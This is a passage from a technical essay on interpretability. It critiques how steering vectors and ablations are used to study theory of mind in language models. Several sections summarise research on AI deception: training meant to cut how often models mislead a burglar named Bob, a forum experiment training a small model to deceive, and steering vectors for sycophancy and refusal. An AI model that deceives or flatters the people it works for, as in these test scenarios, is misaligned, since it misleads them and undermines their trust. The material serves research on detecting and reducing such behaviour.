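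The prompts came in matched pairs. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and misses its move to Juniper Lane. In the other, she watches the truck move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. Alice will look on Elm Avenue in both stories, but her belief is outdated only in the first. Suppose a researcher patches a head from the first story into the second. If the head carries the answer, the model's answer should not change, because it is the same in both stories. If the head carries the fact that the belief is outdated, the model should shift towards the outdated location in the second story, Juniper Lane.

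Heads with the second kind of effect clustered in layers 29 to 35. Other pairs, which changed the answer but kept the belief's status the same, identified a largely different set of heads in layers 36 to 46. When both the status and the answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two simpler comparisons, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads. Results were similar in a second model, Gemma-2-27B-it. The middle layers seem to encode whether the belief is out of date, and later layers then seem to retrieve the location.

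The next two tasks involved no beliefs. One used photograph stories, and the other used short Python programs. In the programs, b is either a copy of the list a, so it keeps its old values when a changes, or another name for the same list, so it changes too. The same heads mattered in all three tasks. The pattern of effects across heads for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.87 with the pattern for code.

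To test whether the signal itself is shared, Sahin and colleagues steered 22 of the heads that respond to outdated beliefs, leaving out those most involved in retrieving the answer. They built separate vectors from belief, photograph and code prompts and compared each with a random vector of equal length. On belief prompts, the photograph vectors moved the answer margin 23.2 logits towards the wrong answer, the belief vectors 20.9 and the code vectors 15.6. A shift of 23 logits multiplies the odds between two answers by about ten billion. The belief vectors had a slightly smaller effect than the photograph vectors, even though the researchers tested them on the same prompts they had built them from, which should have favoured them.

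Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. On photograph prompts, the belief vectors had 68% of the effect of the photograph vectors, and the code vectors had 23%. On code prompts, the belief and photograph vectors had 36% and 39% of the effect of the code vectors. Reversing the vectors reversed the effect. Shuffling them among the 22 heads, which keeps their lengths but puts each in the wrong head, reduced the effect to less than one logit.

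This is strong evidence that the model uses much the same signal for outdated beliefs and outdated photographs. Removing that signal would lower false-belief accuracy, but it would not selectively remove theory of mind. The evidence about bias is much weaker because, when measuring the shift, Sahin and colleagues chose the sign of the vector for each prompt so that it pushed towards the opposite status, towards reality in false-belief stories and away from it in true-belief stories. A vector that only raised or lowered a preference for the real location would pass this test.

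In a second experiment to trace the signal further, Sahin and colleagues took the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts in the residual stream after layer 41, just before the heads that retrieve the answer, and added or subtracted four times that difference. Subtracting it in false-belief stories made those heads attend more to the current location than to the old one, and adding it in true-belief stories did the reverse. They then restored the heads' queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, to their original values. This undid 21% of the shift in the answer margin on false-belief stories and 58% on true-belief stories, compared with 5% and 7% when they restored the queries of other heads in the same layers. So the signal works partly by redirecting attention, but much of its effect arises in other ways.

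The effect on accuracy was less impressive.

| Vector | False-belief accuracy after subtracting | True-belief accuracy after adding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 92.9% |
| False minus true belief | 94.2% | 64.4% |
| Random | 94.7% | 85.8% |
| Built from shuffled labels | 92.0% | 78.2% |

On false-belief stories, the margin moved 13.5 logits towards reality, but accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, compared with 2.2 for a random vector. The fall was presumably small because the model had strongly preferred the right answer beforehand. On true-belief stories, a vector built from shuffled labels, which should carry no information about belief, caused a fall half as large as the real vector did. Adding the real vector also lowered the average probability of the right answer from 90% to 63% on plain questions about where something is. Either a push away from the current location or general disturbance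 would have this effect.

The main difficulty, which Sahin and colleagues acknowledge, is that with only two candidate locations, a pointer (a signal that directs the later heads to the stored belief) is hard to distinguish from a bias in those heads' queries. They recommend using three or more locations, or two characters with different beliefs. The outdated location is also always the first one mentioned in their stories, so a simple preference for early tokens could contribute to the results there. Such a preference is unlikely in the Python programs, because patching kept 89% to 99% of its usual effect when the right answer was at the same position in both programs. The experiments also don't rule out further heads that deal only with beliefs.

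### The word "thinks"

A model can also have the opposite bias, and then a test with only false-belief stories makes it look better than it is. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on 192 versions of 12 stories. Half the versions ended with what the character thinks ("thinks the book is in the ..."), and the rest with what the character does ("goes to get the book from the ..."). The model's answer was whichever location it gave the higher probability. The versions also varied which location the story mentioned first and which last, so a preference for either position could not explain the results.

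With "thinks", models did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief stories. The effect is large in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. These are the scores for three model sizes at the end of pre-training. Each accuracy is based on 48 stories, and d′ and b are calculated from the accuracies.

| Model and wording | True-belief accuracy | False-belief accuracy | d′ | b |
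|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, "goes to" | 100% | 4.2% | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 7B, "thinks" | 68.8% | 56.2% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 13B, "goes to" | 89.6% | 54.2% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 13B, "thinks" | 18.8% | 93.8% | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| 32B, "goes to" | 75.0% | 83.3% | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| 32B, "thinks" | 35.4% | 97.9% | 1.7 | −1.2 |

The calculation treats the 100% as 47.5 out of 48, and the d′ values are rough because there are so few stories. Even so, changing the verb barely affects sensitivity in the 7B and 32B models, while it shifts the bias by more than one unit in every model. The 13B model's score of 94% is not good evidence that it has mastered false beliefs, because four times out of five it also answers that a character who watched the object move thinks it is still in the old place.

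Kouwenhoven and colleagues offer a linguistic explanation. A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would usually say that Alex "knows" it, so saying that Alex "thinks" it suggests that Alex may be wrong. A model could learn from ordinary text that "thinks" often comes before something untrue, and therefore name whichever location is not the real one. People show a similar but much smaller effect.

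They tested the explanation by steering the instruction-tuned 7B model. For each story, the vector was the average difference between the "thinks" and "goes to" versions of the other 11 stories. In layers 10 to 12, adding it to "goes to" stories raised false-belief accuracy and lowered true-belief accuracy, and subtracting it did the opposite. They compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, so the size of the effect is uncertain without a matched random control. But general damage would not normally improve accuracy on one kind of story and lower it on the other, then do the reverse when the vector changes sign. Adding the vector also lowered accuracy on false-belief stories that already contained "thinks", which does look like damage.

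An intervention that weakened this association would remove a tendency tied to one verb. The 13B model's true-belief accuracy would rise, but its false-belief score would fall, so the intervention might seem to have removed theory of mind. A test that uses only one wording cannot rule out this explanation for a lower false-belief score.

### Where a model separates belief from reality

Steele and colleagues asked at what point in its computation a model separates what someone believes from what is real. A typical prompt states, in random order, that Anna believes a cup is blue and that the cup is really red, then asks either what colour Anna thinks it is or what colour it really is. They searched for a small set of directions in the activations such that copying the activations along those directions from another prompt changes the answer predictably. They tested models from the Qwen2.5,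 Mistral and OLMo-2 families.

Steele and colleagues found directions that control which colour the model gives, at the position where it reads the colour. These directions don't distinguish belief from reality. Directions found using questions about belief changed answers about reality 89% to 95% as strongly as directions found for that purpose. Steele and colleagues call this shared store a value slot. A linear probe could still tell perfectly from the activations whether a colour was the believed or the real one, so the activations did contain that information, but outside the directions that controlled the colour.

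The separation happens at the end of the question, in what they call routers. They copied the router's part of the activations from a prompt about another object in a third colour into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model always switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be and never gave the third colour, so the copied activations changed which of the prompt's own colours the model reported. A separate router, nearly at right angles to the first, did the same for the real colour.

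They then deleted each router from an ordinary run. Without the belief router, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on belief questions fell from 95.6% to zero, and the model gave the real colour instead. Deleting the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Deleting the router for the other type of question, or a random set of directions of the same size, had almost no effect.

A score of zero on belief questions can look like a total loss of theory of mind even when the model has lost only the step that selects a belief. The prompt still includes what Anna believes, and on Steele and colleagues' account the slot can still hold that value. Without the selection step, the model defaults to reality. When asked simply what colour the cup is, with no mention of Anna or of facts, the models gave the real colour between 75% and 100% of the time. A score far below chance is therefore weaker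 evidence of an added bias, because breaking the selection of beliefs can also produce such a score by exposing a preference for reality that was already there.

The prompts are very simple, and most state the belief outright. In a separate test, the model had to infer a belief from what a character saw, and changing whom the character saw painting the cup changed the answer in about 99% of cases. In models without instruction tuning, directions found with stated beliefs also controlled answers about inferred beliefs, and vice versa, with 74% to 97% of the strength they had on the kind of belief they were found with, although the two sets of directions only partly overlapped. However, the deletion experiment covers only stated beliefs, and each of its prompts offers one believed colour and one real colour. Because the believed colour is always the one that isn't real, the experiment can't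 distinguish a router for beliefs from a push away from reality. That would require a third colour, one Anna used to believe the cup was.

### Honest, or only naming the real room?

The same ambiguity affects a method for making models less deceptive. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained three models to have similar activations on prompts about the model itself and prompts about someone else. In one pair of otherwise identical prompts, the first says that the model plans to steal an item and would have to point out one room to itself, and the second says that Bob plans to steal it and the model would have to point out a room to Bob. Training reduces the squared difference between the activations on the two prompts at one layer. The researchers hoped that a model that processes others as it processes itself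 would be less likely to mislead them.

The main test adapts a story from Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). In the story, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another contains an expensive one. Both of them want to steal the expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks the model for that room, and sending him to the other one counts as deception. After training, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.3% in Mistral-7B, from 100% to 9.4% in Gemma-2-27B and from 100% to 2.7% in CalmeRys-78B, whereas asking the models to be honest had almost no effect.

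In this story the honest answer is always the room where the object really is, and the same holds for the other two scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room. A bias toward reality would therefore lower the deception rate, just as honesty would. A loss of theory of mind would lower it too, because misleading Bob on purpose requires some grasp of what he will come to believe. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* reports that models that did better on first-order false-belief tasks also tended to deceive more in such stories, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.67.

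Some sample replies in an earlier version of Carauleanu and colleagues' work give reason to doubt that honesty is the full explanation. In one, a trained model sends Bob to the right room, then explains that the plastic fork in the other room is a decoy to mislead others. The answer is honest, but the reasoning still involves deceiving someone. Carauleanu and colleagues themselves say that some of the explanations seem to be attempts to justify the honest answer after the fact.

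Carauleanu and colleagues included a control for the loss of theory of mind. In a scenario called Perspectives, the model and Bob have seen the same object in two different places, and the model is asked where Bob thinks it is. All three models scored 100% before training. Mistral and Gemma still scored 100% afterwards, and CalmeRys scored 95.2%. The models could still give an answer for Bob that differed from their own, so a complete merging of self and other cannot explain the fall in deception.

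Perspectives would also reveal a bias toward reality only if the prompt makes clear where the object really is. If the prompt reports only two conflicting sightings, neither location is established as the real one, and a biased model would pass, just as WBA did when he didn't know where the object was. Mistral's perfect score before training suggests that the task is easy for some reason like this, because the Mistral-7B that Zhu and colleagues tested got only a third of ordinary false-belief stories right. A score of 100% can also hide a large change in the margin, as long as its sign stays the same.

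The treasure hunt gives better evidence, at least for Mistral. The trained Mistral model still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time, even though the prompt states where the treasure is. A general bias toward naming real locations should have lowered that figure, so the honesty or bias that Mistral learned was narrow. In the two larger models, deception in the treasure hunt fell to zero, which fits general honesty and a general bias equally well.

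To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could test the trained models on matched true-belief and false-belief stories and on photograph stories. A bias toward reality would lower accuracy on false beliefs and outdated photographs, while honesty would affect neither. They could also have Bob look for the pencil sharpener while the model's goal is to get the gaming computer. The helpful and honest answer would then be the room with the pencil sharpener. A model that has learned to name the room with the more valuable object, or to assume that Bob shares its goal, would send him to the wrong room.

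## What does a steering vector built from right and wrong answers change?

The steering vectors that Bortoletto and colleagues and Chulo and Joshi used came from right and wrong answers. This is a common way to look for a capability inside a model, and it uses the difference of means again:

v = (average activation on right answers) − (average activation on wrong answers)

Some researchers sort test items by whether the model answered them correctly. Others give the model each question twice, once followed by the right answer and once by a wrong one. Both methods build the steering vector v by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. This cancels what the groups share but keeps every average difference between them, and right and wrong answers usually differ in more than whether the model used the ability. Adding v to improve the ability, or subtracting or deleting v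 to remove it, can therefore change other behavior too.

### What goes into the average

Suppose a model biased toward naming the real state answers 100 true-belief and 100 false-belief stories, and each activation has only three numbers. The first is 1 for a true-belief story and −1 for a false-belief story. The second is 1 if the model is about to name the real state and −1 if it is about to name the earlier state. The third is 1 if the model has computed what the character believes and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose also that the model answers correctly exactly when the third number is 1.

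| Story | Model's answer | Number of stories | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Real state (right) | 90 | (1, 1, 1) |
| True belief | Earlier state (wrong) | 10 | (1, −1, 0) |
| False belief | Earlier state (right) | 30 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| False belief | Real state (wrong) | 70 | (−1, 1, 0) |

The vector depends on which stories go into the two averages.

| Stories used | Story type | Answer given | Working out the belief |
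|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| False-belief stories only | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| True-belief stories only | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ten of each of the four kinds | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the vector is built from all 200 stories, the largest part of it is the difference between story types, because most right answers come from true-belief stories and most wrong answers from false-belief stories. Using only false-belief stories removes that difference, but then every right answer names the earlier state and every wrong answer names the real one, so the vector mostly pushes the model away from naming the real state. Subtracting it would push the model toward naming the real state, which could be mistaken for a loss of theory of mind.

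If Chulo and Joshi built their vector from false-belief stories alone, it can't separate choosing the right answer from choosing the earlier state, because the right answer is the earlier state in every story. Their test put the options in random order, which keeps a vector from favouring one letter but doesn't fix this flaw.

Balancing removes the problem if each kind of story has as many right as wrong answers and both kinds count equally. The answer component is −2 in false-belief stories and 2 in true-belief stories, so equal weighting cancels it. Without equal weighting, 10 right and 10 wrong true-belief answers and 30 right and 30 wrong false-belief answers would cancel the story type but leave an answer component of −1.

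Balancing is only possible if the model gives both right and wrong answers in each class. A model that always names the real state gets every false-belief question wrong and every true-belief question right. Sahin and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting their prompts by what happened in the story instead of by whether the model answered correctly.

Researchers can use the same method to create a preference for an answer deliberately. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studies models that write multiple-choice questions. It groups their activations by where the model is going to put the right answer, and uses the difference between two groups as a vector for moving the answer from one position to the other. If right and wrong answers happen to fall in different positions, a researcher looking for a capability will build much the same vector by accident.

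### What balancing leaves in

Within each kind of story, the ones a model gets right are probably easier, and the model is probably more confident in its answers to them. Balancing by class doesn't remove either difference. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that vectors built from right and wrong answers mostly reflect the model's preferences, meaning how much probability it gives each answer. They tested this on questions about science, social bias and safety with Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models.

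In one experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on pairs of wrong answers to the same question, with no right answers in the training data. The probe learned to predict which of the two answers the model gave the higher probability. On new four-choice science questions, the probe's top-scoring answer was right 78% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% for the answer whose text had the highest average log-probability per token. The probe could find right answers because the model usually prefers them, so a probe or vector that succeeds on ordinary questions may reflect only the model's preference.

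Yu and colleagues built a steering vector by appending a right and a wrong answer to each question and averaging the difference in activations, which cancels out the question's type and difficulty. They built it from questions on which Gemma-3-4B already preferred the right answer, then added it with the same sign on other questions. Whichever answer the model already preferred gained more probability, even when that answer was wrong. The vector therefore strengthened existing preferences instead of moving the model towards the truth.

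The vector also depends on the questions used to build it. Yu and colleagues built a second kind of vector from questions on which the model preferred the wrong answer, still subtracting wrong from right. In a two-dimensional projection, the two kinds of vector pointed in nearly opposite directions. A vector for correctness should not have reversed direction, though such a projection can exaggerate the contrast.

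A probe can learn more than which answer the model prefers, though. On school mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5-3B wrote out its reasoning, a probe trained on problems the model usually solved picked the right answer 78.7% of the time. A probe trained on problems where a wrong answer was more common picked the right answer 70.7% of the time. If the second probe had learned only to favour the model's less common answers, it should have done far worse.

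Vectors built by sorting whole items into right and wrong can also pick up confidence. Probes at the last token before the answer correctly identified which of two questions would get the more consistent answers 63% to 78% of the time. Matching right and wrong items by margin size would reduce the confidence component, if the model makes enough confident mistakes to match with its confident right answers.

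### A repair that added a preference for one word

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) examines a case where almost all the errors fell in one class. The models had to say whether a premise entails or contradicts a statement. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time, so on the main test set it got 99.7% of the 11,427 entailment items right and none of the 4,957 contradiction items.

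Some of those contradictions are doubtful. The test set labels "Alice is next to Charlie" a contradiction of the premise that Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, but three people at a small round table are all next to each other. Such items make up 42% of the contradictions. The model also failed all the others, so its preference for "entailment" is clear even without the doubtful items.

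Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from right and wrong answers and added it at layer 13 of 16, but only on items from rules whose right answer is "contradiction". Accuracy on these items rose to 100%, and accuracy on rules whose right answer is "entailment" did not fall. Anything that makes the model write "contradiction" would get a perfect score on the items where the vector was added. Yuan and Vlachos acknowledge this and use the result as a best case to test further.

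In their test, which they call cross-rule transfer, the researcher finds related rules that the unsteered model handles with at least 95% accuracy, adds the vector on every item from those rules, counts how many answers become wrong, and checks whether the errors are mostly the answer that the vector was meant to promote. The related rules must use the same answer words, such as "contradiction". A trivia test would not show the problem because its questions don't have those answers.

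Steering cut Llama's accuracy on 500 entailment items from 99.6% to 40.4%. All 298 errors were false "contradiction" answers, and Llama had made two of them before steering. Five random samples of 500 gave nearly the same result. A vector extracted with principal component analysis instead cut accuracy to 44.2%. A vector built from failures on ordinary English sentences cut it to 35.4% on a comparable set.

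The test is better at detecting a false repair than at confirming a real one. In its fourth step, an intervention counts as a general repair of the model's reasoning if it leaves accuracy above 95%, but a bias too small to change any answers would also pass.

### The constant and the shuffled labels

If steering only promotes a word, adding a constant to that word's logit should work equally well. Yuan and Vlachos tried a constant of 3, chosen to match the logit shift that the vector caused. When restricted to contradiction items, the constant also gave 100%. On three other reasoning benchmarks, Llama got the same scores with steering as with the constant (50%, 29% and 46%).

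The identical scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Llama answered "entailment" to every question on those benchmarks before steering and "contradiction" to every question afterwards. Any method that made Llama always answer "contradiction" would get the same scores, however it worked.

A more convincing test varied where the vector was added as the model wrote out its reasoning and then a label. Adding it only at the label reproduced the full 100%, while adding it only during the reasoning repaired nothing. The repair therefore did not come from changing the written reasoning.

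The researchers also built a vector after randomly shuffling which items counted as successes and which as failures, so it contained no information about success. Like the original vector, it changed every "entailment" answer on contradiction items to "contradiction". Random vectors of the same length and vectors at right angles to the original changed nothing.

Yuan and Vlachos explain this by saying that shuffled groups still differ in their labels, but a proper shuffle gives both groups about the same mix. With 100 items in each group, the leftover difference in labels is typically about 7% of the original difference and is equally likely to point either way. It could still have a large effect, because the method scales every vector to the same length before adding it. The leftover would also tend to lie along the direction in which the activations vary most, which may well be the label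 direction. If this explains the effect, about half of all shuffles should push towards "entailment" and repair nothing. Yuan and Vlachos report only one outcome, so the control needs to be repeated with many shuffles.

### Two contradictions in the evidence

The paper describes the vector's direction in two incompatible ways. In its description of the method, the vector points from contradiction towards entailment, and the successes are almost all entailment items. Such a vector would be unlikely to make the model answer "contradiction". The successes and failures would also contain the same answer, "entailment", so the vector would reflect the type of item rather than the label, like the pooled vector in the invented example.

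An appendix describes a different construction, with contradiction items in both groups. The successes are 100 items that the model answered correctly after seeing worked examples in the prompt, and the failures are 100 that it got wrong without them. This vector points from "entailment" to "contradiction", the direction needed to produce the 298 errors, so the researchers almost certainly used it. It also includes the effect of the worked examples on the activations, another difference unrelated to the ability.

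Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength restores contradiction detection without destroying the model's competence on entailment. That claim is hard to reconcile with these accuracies from their own table, which they describe as covering steering on all items:

| Steering strength | Accuracy on the main test set | Accuracy on a second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.6% | 50% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
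| 1.5 (used in the transfer test) | 68.3% | 50% |

If these figures are labelled correctly, the model got every entailment and contradiction right with weak steering, and the transfer test used a strength beyond the point where performance collapses. An appendix describes the 100% scores as accuracy on contradiction items only. But in that case the table should show 0% without steering and 100% at strength 1.5. The table may combine results from steering on all items with results from steering on contradictions only.

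The last row is also inconsistent with the transfer test. If the model got all contradictions and 40.4% of entailments right, its accuracy on the main test set would be 58.4%. To reach 68.3%, it would need to get about 55% of entailments right.

Even if the 100% scores are correct, they don't show that steering repaired any reasoning. Shifting every example equally towards one answer can get both classes right only if the model already gave contradictions larger margins towards "contradiction" than it gave entailments. The model would then have had the ability all along, hidden by a strong response bias. Running the transfer test at strength 0.25 would show whether that is the case. The evidence supports the conclusion that the vector mainly promoted a word at strength 1.5, but not the claim that no strength works.

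### Changing what the letters mean

The label in that study was a meaningful word. In a multiple-choice test, the label is usually a letter, so it can be separated from the answer it stands for. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept a vector fixed and changed which letter stood for which answer.

The main test used descriptions of behaviour that a model had to classify as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. The vectors were differences between contexts with different labels rather than between right and wrong answers, but they can pick up the answer letter in the same way. The researchers always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected when building them, so a vector from taboo to expected might promote the idea of expected behaviour or just the letter C.

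Those two possibilities predict different answers when A means "expected", B means "taboo" and C means "normal". The next table shows average changes in log-likelihood margin across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. A change of 3 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 20.

| Meaning of A, B and C | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
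|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Steering favours the old letter every time. In the last two rows, where no letter keeps its old meaning, steering towards a meaning makes the model less likely to choose that meaning over its opposite.

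The vector may still carry some meaning even when the shift is negative. Suppose that pushing towards one option and away from another leaves the third halfway between them. A vector that had a letter effect of 3.6 and no meaning effect would then shift the intended meaning by −1.8 in the last two rows, but the observed average is −0.65. Averaged over the remappings, the results fit a letter effect of about 3.6 and a meaning effect of about 1.0. On that estimate, more than three-quarters of the original gain came from the letters.

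Gao and colleagues next varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the letter more than its row. It also carried over, more weakly, to the symbol that replaced the letter, such as Z or 3 for C. In this larger test, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter in Qwen2.5-7B, but followed the letter in the other three models.

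To find which part of the vector caused the letter effect, they measured which small changes to the activations would most affect the difference between two letters' logits. They summarised the results from many prompts in 4 to 16 directions per model, out of several thousand dimensions. The part of the steering vector in those directions had 15.4% of its squared length, or about 39% of its length. Steering with that part alone kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while steering with the rest kept 1.0%.

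Deleting the letter part doesn't leave a cleaner vector for meaning, because the remainder had little effect on the intended meaning either. Balancing the letter assignments worked better. The researchers built a vector under each of the six assignments, averaged the six and scaled the result back to the original length. On the original letters, the balanced vector's effect was only about a quarter as large, at 1.26 instead of 4.62. When the model answered with the words themselves, the effect rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Letters no longer had a larger effect than meaning in Llama or Gemma, although they still had a slightly larger one in Mistral. The balanced vector was tested only on the kinds of letter assignment used to build it, so its success with words is more informative.

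### Where meaning won

The letter effect is not universal. On MNLI, a collection of premises and statements much like Yuan and Vlachos's task, models on average followed the letters more than the meaning under all five remappings, but Qwen followed the meaning under all five. Qwen was also among the most accurate models without steering, at 61% to 83%, against 36% to 45% for Mistral. Failure to understand the task doesn't seem to fully explain why a model follows letters, though, because Gemma followed them most strongly and had an accuracy of 64% to 67%.

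On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, steering followed the intended meaning rather than the answer letter under all five remappings. The choice of layer may explain this as much as the task does. For three of the four models, Gao and colleagues steered at about half depth on this dataset and three-quarters depth on the other two. When they tried different depths on the taboo task, steering also followed meaning at half depth, but it followed letters in later layers. A fair comparison would use the same layer for all three datasets.

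Results differed again for free-text answers. Gao and colleagues applied published steering vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to two Llama-2 chat models. Three other language models scored 918 free-text answers from 0 to 10, and their scores closely matched human ratings on a sample of 180.

| Behaviour | Multiple-choice preference | Change in open answers |
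|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Rose | +1.60 |
| Refusal | Rose | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | No reliable gain | +1.11 |

The refusal vector made the models prefer the refusing option in the multiple-choice test but did not make them refuse more in their open answers. The sycophancy vector made their open answers more sycophantic, an effect that did not show up in the multiple-choice test. Swapping A and B left the refusal vector's effect almost unchanged, so a preference for one letter does not explain it. A vector can evidently make a model prefer the option that describes a behaviour without making it behave that way. The open answers used twice the steering strength of the multiple-choice test, which makes the lack of extra refusals more surprising and the extra sycophancy less so.

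### Which prompts and positions supply the activations

The letter effect also depended on where in the prompt the researchers recorded the activations. When Gao and colleagues recorded them at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the shift towards the old letter fell by 98%, and scaling the vector up to its usual length did not restore it. At the last token before the answer, the model has already processed the options and is about to select one, so the activations there contain a lot of information about the coming letter.

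Steering tends to work less well when the vector avoids that position. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources of activations while keeping the methods for building and adding vectors the same. They steered three models to mention certain things, adopt a style, refuse or talk nonsense, and counted how often the output showed the target behaviour and was still readable. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over finished answers that showed it. These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, so they overstate what a setting chosen in advance would achieve.

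Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal comes from what the model is about to do rather than what the text already shows. On 16 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, they likewise found that activations from just before the answer steered well, while averages over text that included the answer steered much worse. They also took the stronger vectors built from prompts with finished answers and removed the main direction found just before an answer, which lowered the success rate in Qwen2.5-7B from 52.7% to 33.4%.

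On a multiple-choice test, the position that gives the strongest steering is therefore also the one where the answer's format affects the vector most. Subtracting the activation from a matched prompt can remove some irrelevant information. Ye and colleagues recorded the activation a second time with the same final question and opening words, but without the instructions and examples that called for the behaviour. Subtracting this second activation from the first raised the success rate of simple average vectors from 28.8% to 86.3% in Gemma-2-9B. On a multiple-choice test, the same subtraction would remove the effect of the list of options but not that of the letter the model is about to choose, unless the researcher also varied the letters.

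The source of the activations also matters when an intervention has no effect. If subtracting a vector leaves a capability intact, the activations used to build it may have come from a position that holds little of what drives the behaviour. In that case, the result would provide little evidence about whether a better vector could remove the capability.

### Subtracting the vector instead of adding it

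Yuan and Vlachos studied a repair, and Gao and colleagues studied how to control answers. Neither group tried to remove a capability, but the same errors can occur when that is the aim. In the transfer test, a vector cut Llama's accuracy on symmetric and transitive relations from 99.6% to 40.4%. Every wrong answer was the same word, and adding a constant to that word's logit would have caused the same kind of damage. Someone who saw only the drop in accuracy might report that the vector had removed the model's ability to handle those relations.

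To use the transfer test for removal, researchers should change the related items to ones that have the same possible answers but don't need the capability they want to remove. For theory of mind, suitable items include stories about outdated photographs and questions about what was in Noor's pitcher at first.

Adding a letter vector barely changes how items rank by logit margin, but deleting the letter directions in a late layer could remove most of the difference between the logits for A and B on every item. The margins would then bunch together, and AUC would fall towards 50%. This would look as if the model could no longer tell the two kinds of story apart, even though it might only have lost the ability to choose a letter.

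Asking the model to answer X or Y instead of A or B would be a weak check on this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the component found with A, B and C accounted for 95% of the steering vector's remaining effect on X, Y and Z, and 83% of it on digits. A deletion aimed at one set of symbols could therefore impair the others. Having the model answer in its own words avoids the symbols, although a vector built from right and wrong answers may still bias the model toward particular answers.

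## How can a specific removal be told from general damage?

A strong enough intervention lowers almost any score, because it gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training. An experiment posted on an online forum shows how easily this damage can be mistaken for a specific effect. The author trained a small model to believe it was a detective whose visible reasoning should mislead criminals, then searched for the parts of the model responsible for the deception. In the conversation studied, a reply beginning with "it" was deceptive and one beginning with "yes" was honest, so the author used the probabilities of those two words to measure lying and telling the truth.

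Ablating three attention heads (cancelling their contribution) cut the probability of lying by 28.6%, but it also cut the probability of telling the truth by 33.9%. The odds of lying against telling the truth therefore rose by 8% (0.714/0.661 = 1.08), and the lost probability went to other words. The first figure alone would have suggested that the heads produce the deception. The author concluded that the deception depends on circuitry the model needs for answering questions in general. A simpler explanation is that the three heads help the model begin any ordinary reply.

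The problem here showed up in the second measurement. Researchers can also repeat the intervention with an arbitrary vector or arbitrary heads instead of the chosen ones, or vary the intervention's strength.

### Random vectors of equal length

The easiest check is the matched random control, which repeats the intervention with a random vector of the same length. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tried 50 random vectors at each of three layers, scaled to match real features of the model. Of these, 72%, 60% and 40% at the respective layers changed the model's text in a consistent, visible way. None made the model behave more like an assistant, which was the effect under study, so the control separated that effect from general disturbance.

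The chosen vector sometimes fails this check. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and compared each chosen vector with 20 random ones. In one model, CheXOne, all three chosen vectors changed the score about as much as random vectors did.

Outperforming a random vector is only weak evidence that an intervention is specific. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.014 for 5,120 dimensions. A random vector is therefore nearly at right angles to every direction the model uses, and comparing against it can't show whether another meaningful direction would have worked as well. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector meant to make a Qwen model perform a particular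 task had an effect of 0.54 on a normalised scale, against 0.18 for a random vector, but three other structured vectors scored between 0.61 and 0.67. In a Llama model, the intended vector scored 0.82 and none of the comparison vectors exceeded 0.09, so the method was selective in Llama but not in Qwen. The letter effects that Gao and colleagues found had also survived a comparison with random vectors.

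The random-direction control is even weaker when the intervention deletes a direction. Deleting a direction v of length one changes an activation h by |v·h|, which is typically |h|/√d for a random v in d dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6% of the activation's length. Deleting a direction built from real activations often causes a much larger change, so comparisons with deleted random directions, like the one in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, are easy to pass. A fairer control would delete a direction whose removal changes the activation as much as removing the chosen one does.

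### Random vectors that resemble real activations

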